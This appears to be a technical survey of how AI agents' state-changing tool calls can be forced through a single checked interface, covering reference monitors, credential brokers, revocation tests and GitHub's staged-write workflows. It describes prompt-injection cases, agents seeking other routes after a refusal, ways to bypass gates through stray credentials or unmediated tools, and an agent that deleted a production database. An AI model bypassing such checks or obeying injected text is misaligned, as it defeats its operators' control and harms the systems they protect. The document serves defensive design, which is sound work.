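# Routing all of an AI agent's state-changing actions through one governed interface

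## How an agent acts, and what a single governed interface is

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. Agents read files, run commands, query databases and send messages, and some of them move money. The model itself only writes text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, carries out the request. Every action has to pass through ordinary software before it takes effect, so whoever runs the agent can place a check on that path. A governed interface is the only path through which the agent can change anything, and it has a check that the agent does not control. Operating-system designers worked out what such a check needs in the early 1970s, but the hard part in practice is making sure that the agent has no other path.

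### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains how the company's Claude models use tools. A developer tells the model which tools exist and what arguments each one takes. When the model's reply contains a call to one of the developer's tools, the developer's application runs the operation and sends the output back with the next request. This repeats until a reply contains no such call.

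The documentation for the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building on this loop, describes one example session. A person types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model requests a shell command that runs the tests, and the harness runs it and returns the output, which lists three failures. The model then requests the source file and the test file, and the harness returns both. Next, the model requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run. The tests pass, and the model writes a one-line report. Because the report contains no tool call, the loop ends. The person chose none of these steps, and longer jobs involve many more. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

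*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), which draws on one home-built harness and manual tests of ten others, describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The harness determines whether the requested action runs, even if its builder never considered the question. A harness that runs every requested action has a policy of permitting everything.

### Why instructions to the model are not enough

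Developers often write prohibitions into an agent's prompt, such as an instruction to stay away from production systems. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, an access-control design published by the network company Cloudflare, argues that these instructions shape the agent's behaviour but don't enforce anything, because the agent can be persuaded to ignore them.

The simplest failure involves no attacker. A model misreads the task or mistakes one database for another, then outputs a well-formed request for a harmful action.

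An attacker can also steer an agent through prompt injection. The model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a web page, document or tool result for an instruction and follow it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarised two surveys of the public web. Google, using an archive of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month, found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security firm Forcepoint found a page containing a complete PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for any agent able to make payments. Neither company saw signs of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, and some of the injections were pranks.

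Training the model to resist such text offers limited protection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites a test of twelve proposed defences in which human attackers had a 100% success rate. Those attackers were skilled and persistent, so the figure probably overstates the danger of any given web page, but a security boundary has to hold against such attackers.

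An agent plans as it goes, and nobody can list its possible plans beforehand. When a harness refuses a tool call, it returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Users usually want this persistence, but it means that a refusal on one route can lead the model to look for another, even when no injected text is involved. A check that covers only one of several routes may therefore protect much less than someone reading its log of refusals would think.

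### Reading and changing

A state-changing action alters something outside the agent's reasoning, such as by writing or deleting data, making a payment or sending a message. A read-only action returns information without changing anything. Checking only state-changing actions would be convenient, and harnesses do sort their tools into these two kinds. In the Agent SDK, the tools that open files, find them by name and search their contents count as read-only and may run in parallel, while the tools that edit files or run shell commands run one at a time. For a custom tool, the developer sets the label with readOnlyHint. The label helps with scheduling, but it doesn't stop a mislabelled tool from writing.

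Shell commands are hard to check because the same shell tool can list a folder or delete it. A checker can learn almost nothing from the tool's name, so it has to interpret the command. Joshi proposes that a harness should approve a command without asking only when it can read the command exactly, but lists this rule as unresolved, and Joshi's own harness failed it in a self-assessment. Even an exact reading may not show what a command will do. The test run in the auth.ts example looks like a request for information, but it executes whatever code the project's test script contains.

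Web requests are less obviously state-changing. To fetch a page, an agent sends an address to a server, and the address can contain text that the agent picked up elsewhere. If that text includes a customer's record, whoever runs the server now has it, even though the tool has only "read" a page and no file has changed on the agent's side. The agent's speed makes this worse. Silverlock points out that an agent with a database connection and an outbound path can copy a table to an outside server before controls tuned to human behaviour have finished sampling. The cautious course is to treat any request that leaves the organisation as state-changing, and to treat a shell the same way unless something beneath it limits what it can reach.

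### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the classic statement of what a check must satisfy. It is the report of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that any of those people might be hostile and could write and run programs on the machine. Someone running an agent with a shell faces a fairly similar situation.

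The panel's answer was the reference monitor: a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of authorised uses. It has three required properties:

- The programs under its control cannot tamper with it.
- It runs on every reference. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
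- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether the other two properties hold.

Anderson applied these requirements to a working system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which amounts to a partial reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system as part of the check did not solve the problem, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. A harness that inspects each tool call and then starts the tool with full privileges on the machine has much the same defect.

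The report also questioned the value of testing a system by attacking it. Hired attackers can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the system's security remains unknown. The reference monitor is also limited because it depends on correct identification of the user, secure communications and premises, and working hardware.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles drawn from the field's experience, two of which matter most here. The first, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, maintenance and shutdown. It also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since.

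The other principle, fail-safe defaults, which security engineers now call default deny, means that the system refuses an action unless a rule explicitly permits it. E. L. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel, had suggested it in 1965. Default deny makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice, because a forgotten permission blocks legitimate work and somebody soon complains. If the system instead allowed everything not explicitly forbidden, a forgotten rule would let a harmful action through, and in normal use nobody may notice. This argument seems stronger for agents than for the programs of 1975, because an agent may attempt actions that no rule-writer imagined. Modern policy languages such as Cedar deny by default.

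Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Approval prompts in today's agents serve this purpose. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), one of several recent papers to apply the 1970s criteria to agents, contributes an implementation and a measurement, and claims no novelty in the principles or their application.

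### Clark and Wilson's approved procedures

The reference monitor grew out of military secrecy, where the main worry was who could read what. The closest ancestor of the governed interface is a commercial model proposed in 1987 by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They argued that businesses care more about improper changes to their records than about who can read them. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their policy as resting on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

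Under the Clark–Wilson model, users cannot access protected data directly. Only approved procedures may change it, and each must take the data from one valid state to another. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it, and every procedure must log enough for an auditor to reconstruct what happened. A procedure that accepts unvetted input from outside must either reject it or perform only valid transactions, whatever the input contains.

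Clark and Wilson's model closely resembles a governed interface if "agent" replaces "user" and "tool" replaces "procedure", and its rule about outside input reads almost like a defence against prompt injection. But the model doesn't fit general-purpose tools. Clark and Wilson had in mind procedures like posting an invoice, which an auditor can examine and certify. A shell is a procedure that can do nearly anything, so no one could certify it in their sense.

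### Deciding and enforcing

A governed interface has a decision component and an enforcement component. The decision component takes a description of a proposed action and returns permission or refusal. The enforcement component sits on the action's path, gets the decision, and either lets the action through or stops it. If a path has no enforcement component, the decision component cannot stop actions that take it.

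In Silverlock, an "Access Engine" decides whether a given agent, on a given task, may perform a given action on a given resource, while the harness and the network boundary each enforce the task's policy. In the paper's worked example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers, and one ledger entry contains injected text telling it to attach the full account history to a support case. By then the policy has withdrawn the support tool because the agent has read protected data. The harness refuses the call, and the network boundary separately refuses a direct connection to the same destination. The harness can tell a read from an update, while the network boundary can often identify only a destination, but it also detects connections from child processes that never passed through the harness.

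In Silverlock's design, the software manages the handover between the jobs by freezing the complete request, including the recipient and every argument that affects its scope, and then executing that frozen version. Otherwise, an agent could get permission for one action and carry out another.

Separation also lets developers verify the deciding part alone. In *Agenra* (2026), Python code forwards each call to a small core, which decides on it. The core is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the proofs cover functions in the core. The Python code, the declarations about where data came from and the behaviour of outside tools must still be trusted. Anderson's third property therefore holds for the decision but not for the whole path a call takes.

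### Three meanings of "one interface"

Engineers who say that an agent acts through one interface may mean any of three arrangements, and these fail in different ways.

The first is a single dispatcher inside the harness, code that all tool calls pass through. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) installs its gate at this point in an agent framework. The gate works only if every effect passes through it. An accompanying scanner searches code for calls that bypass the gate, but it misses calls assembled at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries. The paper therefore claims only that the scanner makes accidental bypass harder. *Kairos* (2026) identifies a wider limit, which is that a monitor at the dispatcher can observe only the actions the agent declares. If the declared action is "run this script", the monitor cannot observe what the script does.

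Some tools also run outside the dispatcher's control. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers (outside programs connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard) must enforce their own limits. Anthropic runs its web-fetching and code-execution tools on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives notice of an operation only after it has finished. A system with a dispatcher must therefore still trust the harness, the tools and every process they start.

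The second arrangement is a gateway, a separate service between the agent and its tools that checks each call before forwarding it. This moves the check out of the harness, where a compromised tool might interfere with it, but still assumes that no action can bypass the gateway. *Stop Means Stop* also describes a stricter set-up in which the operating system's kernel lets a tool process connect to the gate and blocks every other network destination. This closes the network routes it covers, but doesn't stop actions that don't use the network, such as deleting a local file.

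In the third arrangement, only a broker holds the credentials for state changes, and it makes those changes on the agent's behalf. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) requires every path for changing the infrastructure to reject all credentials except the broker's. An agent may still find another way to reach the cloud provider's interface, but its request will fail. For remote systems this looks like the strongest of the arrangements, since blocking a request no longer depends on having found every route. It still requires trusting the broker, which becomes a very attractive target, and the access rules of each system behind it. It also assumes that the agent can't find a standing credential, meaning a password, key or token that works outside any single approved action. It doesn't prevent actions that need no credential, such as overwriting files that the agent's process can already write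 to.

A deployment can combine all three. To compare real systems, it helps to put the same four questions to each:

1. What passes the check? The answer may be every tool call, only the calls to certain tools, or only the changes to certain remote systems.
2. Who decides? It may be a fixed rule, a program that takes earlier actions into account, another model, or a person.
3. What happens on refusal? The agent may receive an error and carry on, the action may wait for a person's approval, or the whole run may stop.
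4. Which other routes remain? This is the hardest to answer from a product's documentation, and it is why tools such as guardscope classify an agent's execution paths by whether a check sees them.

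## A broker that alone holds the credentials: the Sovereign Execution Broker

A cloud platform accepts a change from anyone who presents a credential with the right permissions. An agent that holds such a credential can change production systems whether or not its harness checks the tool call first. *Sovereign Execution Broker*, published in June 2026 by Jun He and Deying Yu of OpenKedge.io, describes a research prototype of the broker arrangement for cloud infrastructure. The agent can only propose changes, and the broker carries them out.

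Ordinary cloud permissions are fairly coarse. They specify which operations an identity may call on which resources. If an agent needs to open one port for a new service, an administrator might give it permission to edit firewall rules. That permission also lets the agent open any other port, including one specified in an injected instruction. The broker instead checks whether one particular change, which another system approved earlier, is still valid at the moment of execution.

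### Proposal, admission and execution

In this design, the agent proposes a change. An admission system, the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, examines the proposal and, if it passes, signs a certificate. The broker then verifies the certificate and makes the change. "Sovereign" means only that the organisation running the system keeps control of the policies, signing keys and credentials.

Admission isn't enough by itself. If the agent still has a working credential, it can skip admission and call the cloud platform directly, and nobody has to check the certificate. The infrastructure may also change between admission and execution.

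He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, set out how a proposal becomes a certificate. Software first converts the agent's request into a structured contract, which names the target and the operation, the conditions that must hold before and after, and a way to undo the change. It then attaches a cryptographic fingerprint of the evidence, such as performance measurements, the current configuration and an incident ticket. A scorer estimates how much damage the change could do:

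$$R = w_1 B + w_2 P + w_3 D + w_4 I + w_5 U$$

$B$ measures how many resources and services the contract affects, $P$ the extra privileges it needs, $D$ the sensitivity of the data, $I$ the difficulty of reversing the contract and $U$ the uncertainty in the evidence. Engineers set the weights, $w_1$ to $w_5$, by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with expert judgement, erring towards more scrutiny when the evidence is poor.

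The score, the organisation's policy and any legal constraints together determine one of six levels. At the lowest level the agent can only ask diagnostic questions. Restarting a service that stores no data needs only a policy check, while a rollback also needs votes from a group of automated validators. Firewall changes and log exports need the validators' votes and several human signatures, each tied to the exact contract and evidence. No certificate can authorise an agent to delete audit logs.

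The scorer decides how much scrutiny a proposal gets, yet He and Yu exclude it from the components that the design has to trust. A score that is too low could let a dangerous change through with little scrutiny. Policy can partly protect against this by setting a minimum level of scrutiny for a whole class of actions, which a low score can't override.

### Opening port 443

*Sovereign Execution Broker* uses a running example in which an operations agent tries to change a firewall on Amazon Web Services (AWS) so that a new service can receive encrypted web traffic.

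1. The agent proposes opening port 443 to the address range 10.0.0.0/16, a block of 65,536 private addresses. It has no credential that could edit the firewall.
2. The admission system checks the proposal against the company's firewall policy and signs a certificate. The certificate contains the contract, the evidence, a validity period, the current policy version, a revocation number and a one-use number.
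3. Before anyone uses the certificate, another process decommissions the subnet that the rule was meant for.
4. The software around the agent presents the certificate and asks the broker to open the port. The signature is genuine and the request matches the contract. But the broker also reads the live state of the network, finds that the subnet is no longer valid, and refuses.
5. The broker signs a record of the refusal that names the failed check. It never creates a credential, so the request has nothing with which to change the firewall.

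If the subnet had still existed, the broker would have obtained a temporary credential limited to that operation on that firewall group, opened the port and signed a record of the outcome.

The problem in the example can arise without a malicious agent. The proposal was reasonable and the admission system was right to accept it, but the facts changed afterwards. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It probably matters more when a change needs human signatures, since people can take hours to respond. In the companion paper's version of the firewall example, a port-443 rule gets a score of 8.5 and goes to both validators and human signatories.

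### What the broker checks

The broker executes a request only if eight conditions all hold. *Sovereign Execution Broker* joins them in a conjunction, in which each term stands for one passed check:

$$\text{signature} \wedge \text{match} \wedge \text{time} \wedge \text{policy version} \wedge \text{revocation} \wedge \text{drift} \wedge \text{replay} \wedge \text{scopeability}$$

- Signature: the admission system really signed this certificate, and nobody has altered it since.
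- Match: the request carries the certificate's identifier and one-use number, and its operation, target and parameters fit the contract. An agent can't get a certificate for restarting a service and use it to delete a database.
- Time: the request falls within the certificate's validity period.
- Policy version: the policy in force at admission is still the active one.
- Revocation: the revocation number in the certificate equals the current one.
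- Drift: the live state of the target is close enough to the state that the admission system saw.
- Replay: nobody has used this certificate's one-use number before.
- Scopeability: something on the path can enforce every limit in the contract.

The revocation number, or epoch, is a single counter for the whole system. When an operator increases it, every certificate with the old number stops working. The broker therefore doesn't need to keep a list of individual revocations, but revoking certificates in response to an emergency in one part of the infrastructure also invalidates pending certificates for unrelated changes elsewhere. A new policy version has the same effect, because the policy check requires an exact match.

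Drift needs a definition of "close enough". The broker selects the parts of the recorded and live states that matter to the contract, measures the difference between them, and compares it with $\epsilon_C$, the tolerance set for that contract:

$$\text{Distance}(\text{Project}(E_{admit}), \text{Project}(S_t)) \le \epsilon_C$$

$E_{admit}$ is the evidence at admission and $S_t$ is the live state. The formula's effect depends mostly on which parts are chosen as relevant and what tolerance is set. With zero tolerance, the prototype refused every request whose target had changed at all since admission, and the test changes included edits to descriptions and tags. These refusals made up 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload where other processes were also making changes. A looser setting would avoid many unnecessary refusals, but someone would have to know in advance which differences are harmless.

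The check can also miss changes made shortly before the broker acts. A cloud platform may report an old state for a while after a change, so the broker can compare the evidence with outdated information. Another process can also alter the target after the broker reads it but before the broker's own change arrives.

Scopeability requires that either the platform or a compulsory proxy can enforce each limit in the contract. If neither can, the broker refuses the request before creating a credential. This seems sensible, because otherwise a certificate could specify a narrow change while the credential behind it allowed a broad one. For example, AWS can limit a temporary credential to adding inbound rules on one firewall group, but its permission language may not be able to express "only port 443, and only from this range". In that case the prototype sends the request through the broker's own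 proxy, which checks the port and address range against the contract before forwarding the request.

### Temporary credentials and the one-use number

Once the checks pass, the broker requests a credential for the approved operation from the platform's identity service. Only the broker and its proxy hold the credential. On AWS, the prototype requests a 900-second session, which AWS confirms is the shortest it offers for a role. An AWS session policy can narrow the role's permissions but not widen them.

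For Kubernetes, a system that runs and manages software containers across many machines, the prototype requests a token that lasts 60 seconds, but the token it receives may well last longer. Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes* gives a minimum of ten minutes for service account tokens placed in containers. Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* (2019), the design document for the interface that the prototype calls, warns that the issuer may return a token with a different lifetime from the one requested. A safer estimate of the harm from a leaked token would assume a lifetime of ten minutes or more on Kubernetes and fifteen minutes on AWS.

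The one-use number, or nonce, prevents a certificate from being used twice. Before creating a credential, the broker writes the certificate's identifier and nonce to a database table that accepts each pair only once. If two copies of a request arrive together, the second write fails and the broker refuses that copy. But the nonce has no effect on a credential that already exists. Someone who stole a 15-minute AWS credential could keep using it until it expired, within the limits that AWS and the proxy enforce. Increasing the revocation number wouldn't stop them, because the broker checks that number before it creates the credential.

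Crashes make it hard to guarantee that a change happens only once. If the broker stops after reserving the nonce but before contacting the platform, the nonce stays used and the agent must apply for a new certificate. If it stops during the call, it is unclear whether the change happened. The broker therefore labels each change with an idempotency token computed from the certificate's identifier and nonce. After a restart, it looks up the token on the platform and records the result. If the platform offers no reliable lookup, the broker treats the certificate as used.

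The broker also fails closed, meaning that it refuses a request when it can't complete a check. It refuses an individual request if the platform doesn't return the live state. It also fetches the revocation number every five seconds and discards its copy after five seconds, so if it loses contact with the revocation service, it refuses all requests until the connection returns. This stops an attacker from using revoked certificates by cutting the broker off from the service. However, a broken connection can also block every change the agents try to make, including a repair. For emergencies, the design has a separate route with its own credentials, which only human operators can use.

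Some designs let the agent hold a temporary credential. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker gives each agent a short-lived token limited to its part of the task. The token is tied to the identity of the software the agent runs in, so a thief can't use it from elsewhere, and the broker still checks every tool call. The design suits chains of agents because each agent can pass on a narrower token, and revoking a token also revokes those further down the chain. But a hijacked agent can still do whatever its token allows, whereas in He and Yu's design it would also need a certificate for the specific change.

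### Making the broker the only route

*Sovereign Execution Broker* states that an agent with standing credentials can bypass both admission and the broker unless the target platform rejects changes from everyone except the broker. The platform must reject changes even from ordinary service accounts and developers' own machines, because an agent may run on one of those machines or find a credential there.

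On AWS, organisation-wide rules deny high-risk changes unless the request comes from the broker's role or from a temporary session that the broker created and labelled with a certificate identifier and nonce. A permission ceiling lets the agents' own roles submit proposals and read evidence but not change production. Only the broker may take on the roles that can make changes, and those roles require the broker's labels. Where AWS can't enforce a parameter, the request must go through the broker's proxy.

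On Kubernetes, the agents' service accounts can observe the system and create proposals, but only the broker's account can create, update, patch or delete protected resources. An admission webhook also checks each change before Kubernetes accepts it, and rejects any that doesn't carry an identifier and nonce matching a valid certificate in the broker's records. If an administrator accidentally gave an agent write permission, the webhook would still check the agent's changes.

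With these settings in place, the weak point is the list of identities and permissions. If an old deployment key with write access is forgotten in a configuration file, an agent that finds it could bypass the broker and change whatever the key can reach. A stray token of this sort was involved when an agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS. Established organisations may have many such keys, and the paper lists moving away from standing credentials among the design's operational burdens.

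The paper also sketches a proof that an untrusted agent can't cause a production change without a valid certificate. The proof assumes that the agent has no usable credential and that the platform rejects all identities outside the broker's path, so it follows almost immediately that the agent can't bypass the broker. The proof is useful mainly as a list of conditions an administrator has to meet.

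Even when perfectly configured, the broker will execute a harmful proposal if the admission system certifies it. He and Yu acknowledge that false evidence from a compromised but authorised source could be accepted, since its signature would be genuine. Adding validators may help less than expected. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) considers several validators that follow the protocol correctly but still endorse the same invalid change, and concludes that their certificate reduces risk only under stated assumptions. Validators built on similar language models might well make the same mistakes.

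### What the measurements cover

The prototype is about 4,200 lines of Go. *Sovereign Execution Broker* evaluates it with three copies running on AWS, which share a database and call the real AWS and Kubernetes credential services. Each configuration had 100 warm-up runs and then 5,000 measured trials, one request at a time. The two tasks were changing a Kubernetes deployment and adding an inbound firewall rule on AWS.

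| Median time | Kubernetes change | AWS firewall change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call, no broker | 12.5 ms | 85.0 ms |
| Call through a proxy with fixed policies | 21.0 ms | 93.2 ms |
| Call through the full broker | 40.7 ms | 221.9 ms |
| Time added by the broker | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| – reading live state for the drift check | 12.1 ms | 85.3 ms |
| – creating the credential | 12.1 ms | 46.7 ms |

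The totals for the full broker are estimates, made by adding its measured overhead to the time of a direct call. In the slowest 1% of trials, the broker added at least 47.1 ms on Kubernetes and 284.1 ms on AWS. The cryptography took less than a third of a millisecond, and nearly all the rest was spent waiting for other services. The paper's conclusion gives 195 ms for the AWS overhead, and the text gives 105.2 ms for creating an AWS credential. Replacing the 46.7 ms in the table with 105.2 ms produces almost exactly 195 ms, so both figures may be left over from an earlier round of measurements.

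A delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters for a firewall change. But the figures exclude admission, which for a firewall rule includes the validators and the human signatures, and would take up nearly all of an agent's waiting time. The broker handled up to 820 requests a second on Kubernetes and 240 on AWS, where Amazon's rate limits capped it. That is probably plenty for infrastructure changes, but not for systems that adjust themselves many times a second.

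Revocation took 2.6 seconds on average to reach the broker, and 5.2 seconds at most, because of the five-second polling interval. A certificate can therefore still work for a few seconds after an operator cancels it.

The security tests covered nine kinds of fault, with 1,000 cases of each. They included missing and malformed certificates, requests that didn't match their certificate, reused nonces, out-of-date policy and revocation numbers, a changed subnet, forbidden parameters and a lost connection to the revocation service. The broker rejected every case, but after a lost connection it did so only once its five-second copy had expired. In a separate test of 50 crashes, the 25 before the call to the platform led to no change. In the other 25, the recovery process recorded the correct outcome without repeating any change. The test software simulated the lost connections and database crashes,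 whereas the speed measurements used live services.

These results show that the checks work as written, which is useful but not very surprising, because each fault in the list corresponds to a check that the broker was built to make. None of the nine faults involves bypassing the broker and sending a change to AWS or Kubernetes with another identity's credential, which is the failure the paper itself identifies as fatal. The comparison with direct access doesn't test this either, because it measures only time. The evidence that the broker is the only route therefore comes from the recommended configuration, not from an attempt to bypass the broker.

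### Revocations that reach only some enforcement points

Withdrawing permission is fairly easy in a system with one revocation counter and a few brokers. Larger systems often have many gateways, each storing its own copy of an agent's permissions, and a revocation has to reach all of them. Liu, Yu and Zhang tested what happens when it reaches only some in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (October 2026).

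They divide a revocation into six stages:

- C0: the issuer records it.
- C1: the sender queues a message.
- C2: the receiver acknowledges the message.
- C3: the receiver stores it.
- C4: every gateway installs the refusal and confirms this.
- C5: no forbidden effect occurs through any of those gateways during a fixed observation period.

An operator's screen might well report success at C2 or C3, but the receiver can still fail to pass the message on after C3. A run that fails this way can look identical up to C3 to one that succeeds, so a monitor that stops at C3 cannot tell them apart.

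The main experiment used 16 machines on AWS, including eight gateways and two receivers, each serving four gateways. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent out the revocations. A firewall rule cut the second receiver off from its gateways without affecting anything else. That receiver kept acknowledging and storing every revocation, while its four gateways kept accepting the old permission. In each of 30 repetitions, 112 of 225 test calls went through and changed files or database rows. None did when the connection worked or after the researchers restored it. A second set of 16 machines gave identical results.

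The experiment shows that a revocation can appear successful at both the sender and the receiver while half the gateways do not act on it. As Liu and colleagues point out, the 49.78% share does not measure how often this happens in practice. It follows from the set-up, in which they assigned 112 of the 225 calls to the second receiver's gateways.

Another experiment used an agent that chose its own actions. An unmodified agent from the MCPMark benchmark, running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, worked on ten file and database tasks. The software revoked the agent's permission after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the receiver didn't pass the revocation on, the agent made 344 further calls across another 20 runs and produced 145 changes. The agent was not very competent, completing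 its task by the benchmark's criteria in only 4 of the experiment's 60 runs. A stronger model might make better or worse use of the same continued access.

He and Yu's broker avoids this failure by discarding its revocation number after five seconds. It needs fresh confirmation to keep working, whereas the gateways in the experiment continued until someone told them to stop. Requiring confirmation can also block legitimate actions. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues where revocation messages failed to reach about a fifth of the gateways, a design that checked permission on every call and refused on error lost 20% of legitimate availability. Expiry doesn't help if the broker promptly receives an outdated revocation number. *Sovereign Execution Broker* notes that multiple brokers need a consistent shared copy of the number, but its tests don't include a revocation service that returns an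 old one.

### Faramesh: a signed permit for each action

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, January 2026) proposes a similar separation that does not require a central broker. Software first converts each proposed action into a standard form, so that "deploy the payments service to production" and two differently worded tool calls with the same meaning produce the same fingerprint. A decision component then permits, defers or denies the action. The program that executes the action must refuse to act without a signed permit for that exact fingerprint.

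A deferred action waits for a person's approval. The decision component then evaluates the action again under the current policy and state, treating the approval as one more fact, so approval alone doesn't release the action. This addresses much the same problem as the broker's drift check, as long as the recorded state includes whatever has changed.

The tests ran on a single laptop-class machine with specially built executors. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, and a million duplicate requests caused no double execution. The reported coverage of 99.93% in normal operation is harder to reconcile with these results. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of execution attempts that didn't result in an execution without a valid permit. Read literally, that means about 7 in every 10,000 attempts did result in one. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed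 requests in the test software.

The larger difference is what each design has to trust. Fatmi assumes that the check covers every execution path and that every executor obeys it. Any tool that does not request a permit is an unmediated channel. He and Yu instead rely on the cloud platform to reject the wrong credential, which works even if a tool is badly written. Fatmi recommends, but does not require, issuing credentials only after a permit. The released version of Faramesh goes some way in this direction. In its example of a local run, it removes the OpenAI and Stripe keys from the agent's environment, routes network traffic through a proxy, and labels the resulting protection "PARTIAL".

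## Writes staged during the run and applied afterwards: GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies changes after the agent has exited, whereas He and Yu's broker makes each change while the agent is still running. During the run, the agent has read-only access to GitHub and can only record requests for changes. Separate jobs with write permission then check these requests, which GitHub calls safe outputs, and carry them out.

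GitHub hosts code in repositories, where people report problems as issues and propose code changes as pull requests. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, runs jobs in response to events in a repository, such as a new issue. An agentic workflow is one of these automations with a coding agent inside it. The person writing the workflow describes the desired outcome in plain text. GitHub said at launch that they can choose among agents such as Copilot CLI, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The system left preview on 28 October 2026 and is now available on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). GitHub has not published adoption figures since then.

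### One bug fix from start to finish

A workflow file has settings at the top and instructions to the agent below them. A minimal file for fixing a bug might look like this:

```yaml
---
on: workflow_dispatch
permissions:
  contents: read
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1
---
Find out why the parser test fails. Fix the cause and
propose the change as a pull request.
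```

The first setting lets a person start the workflow by hand. The next two let the agent read the code and contact a short list of basic network destinations. The last permits one kind of write, opening a pull request, at most once per run. A compiler turns the file into a standard Actions file, so an organisation's existing rules for Actions still apply (GitHub, 2026). It also splits the work into separate jobs, each with its own permissions.

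GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the design from March 2026, and GitHub's *Security Architecture* together give the course of a run:

1. The agent reads the repository, runs the test and edits its own working copy of the code. Its GitHub token can't push those edits back.
2. The agent calls a tool named create_pull_request with a title and a description. A small server beside the agent checks that the call has the required fields and adds it as one line to a file.
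3. The agent exits. GitHub Actions stores the file of requests and the code changes where later jobs can download them.
4. A detection job gives these files to a second agent, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. This agent has no write permission and returns only a pass or a fail. If it returns a fail, the workflow ends without writing anything.
5. A job with write permission checks that the author allowed this type of request and counts the requests against the limit of one.
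6. The job cleans the text. It removes strings that look like credentials and replaces links to unlisted domains with "(redacted)".
7. The job opens the pull request, with a footer linking to the run that produced it. A person can then review the code and decide whether to merge it.

Most of these checks run after the agent has finished. The agent therefore can't respond to a refusal by trying another route, but it also can't correct an honest mistake. If the agent in the example asked for two pull requests, the job would reject both, and somebody would have to run the workflow again. For this reason, some simple checks run while the agent is still working. The comment tool immediately rejects placeholder text such as "test", so that the agent can still submit a real comment.

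### Write types the author did not declare

The server beside the agent offers tools only for the types of write that the author listed. In the bug-fix example, the agent has no tool for closing an issue or posting a comment. It can report that a tool it needs is missing, and this feature is on by default.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) also limits what a hijacked agent could do by forging a request in the file. It requires each write job to have only the permissions that its declared types need, so a job that creates issues can write issues but can't push code. This second barrier is weaker in the bug-fix example, because a job needs permission to write code before it can open a pull request containing new code.

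According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs* reference page, a workflow with no declared types can still create one issue per run unless the author sets `create-issue` to false. A failed run also creates an issue by default. These are small exceptions to default deny, but they could surprise someone who assumed that an empty configuration permits no writes.

Within a declared type, the defaults can be fairly permissive. An agent allowed to submit code reviews can also approve pull requests, unless the author restricts the kinds of review. Permission to remove labels covers every label, which matters because repositories often use labels to start other automations. Partly as a defence against prompt injection, GitHub lets authors list blocked label patterns, which take precedence over allowed ones.

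Most types of write have a default limit per run. A run can create one issue, one pull request and one comment, and can close ten pull requests. Code scanning alerts have no limit. Because the limits apply to each run separately, they don't cap the total when outsiders can start runs. If a workflow comments on every new issue, someone who opens a hundred issues may get a hundred comments. GitHub acknowledges that an agent can still use substantial resources within the limits, and recommends monitoring and quotas.

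### Closing the other routes

Staging protects a repository only if the agent can't write to it in some other way. In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, all processes share one trust domain, and tokens are often stored in environment variables or files that any of them can read. *Under the hood* points out that an injected agent with a shell could search for those tokens and upload them or hide them in a public comment. GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container and keeps the tokens in other components. This resembles the design in which only the broker holds credentials, except that GitHub's write jobs receive theirs only after the agent has finished.

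The agent's container can reach the internet only through a firewall. Rules in the operating system redirect its web traffic to a proxy, which forwards requests only to domains the author has listed. The process that installs these rules drops its permission to change them before starting the agent. This meets Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement if the operating system and the containers are not compromised.

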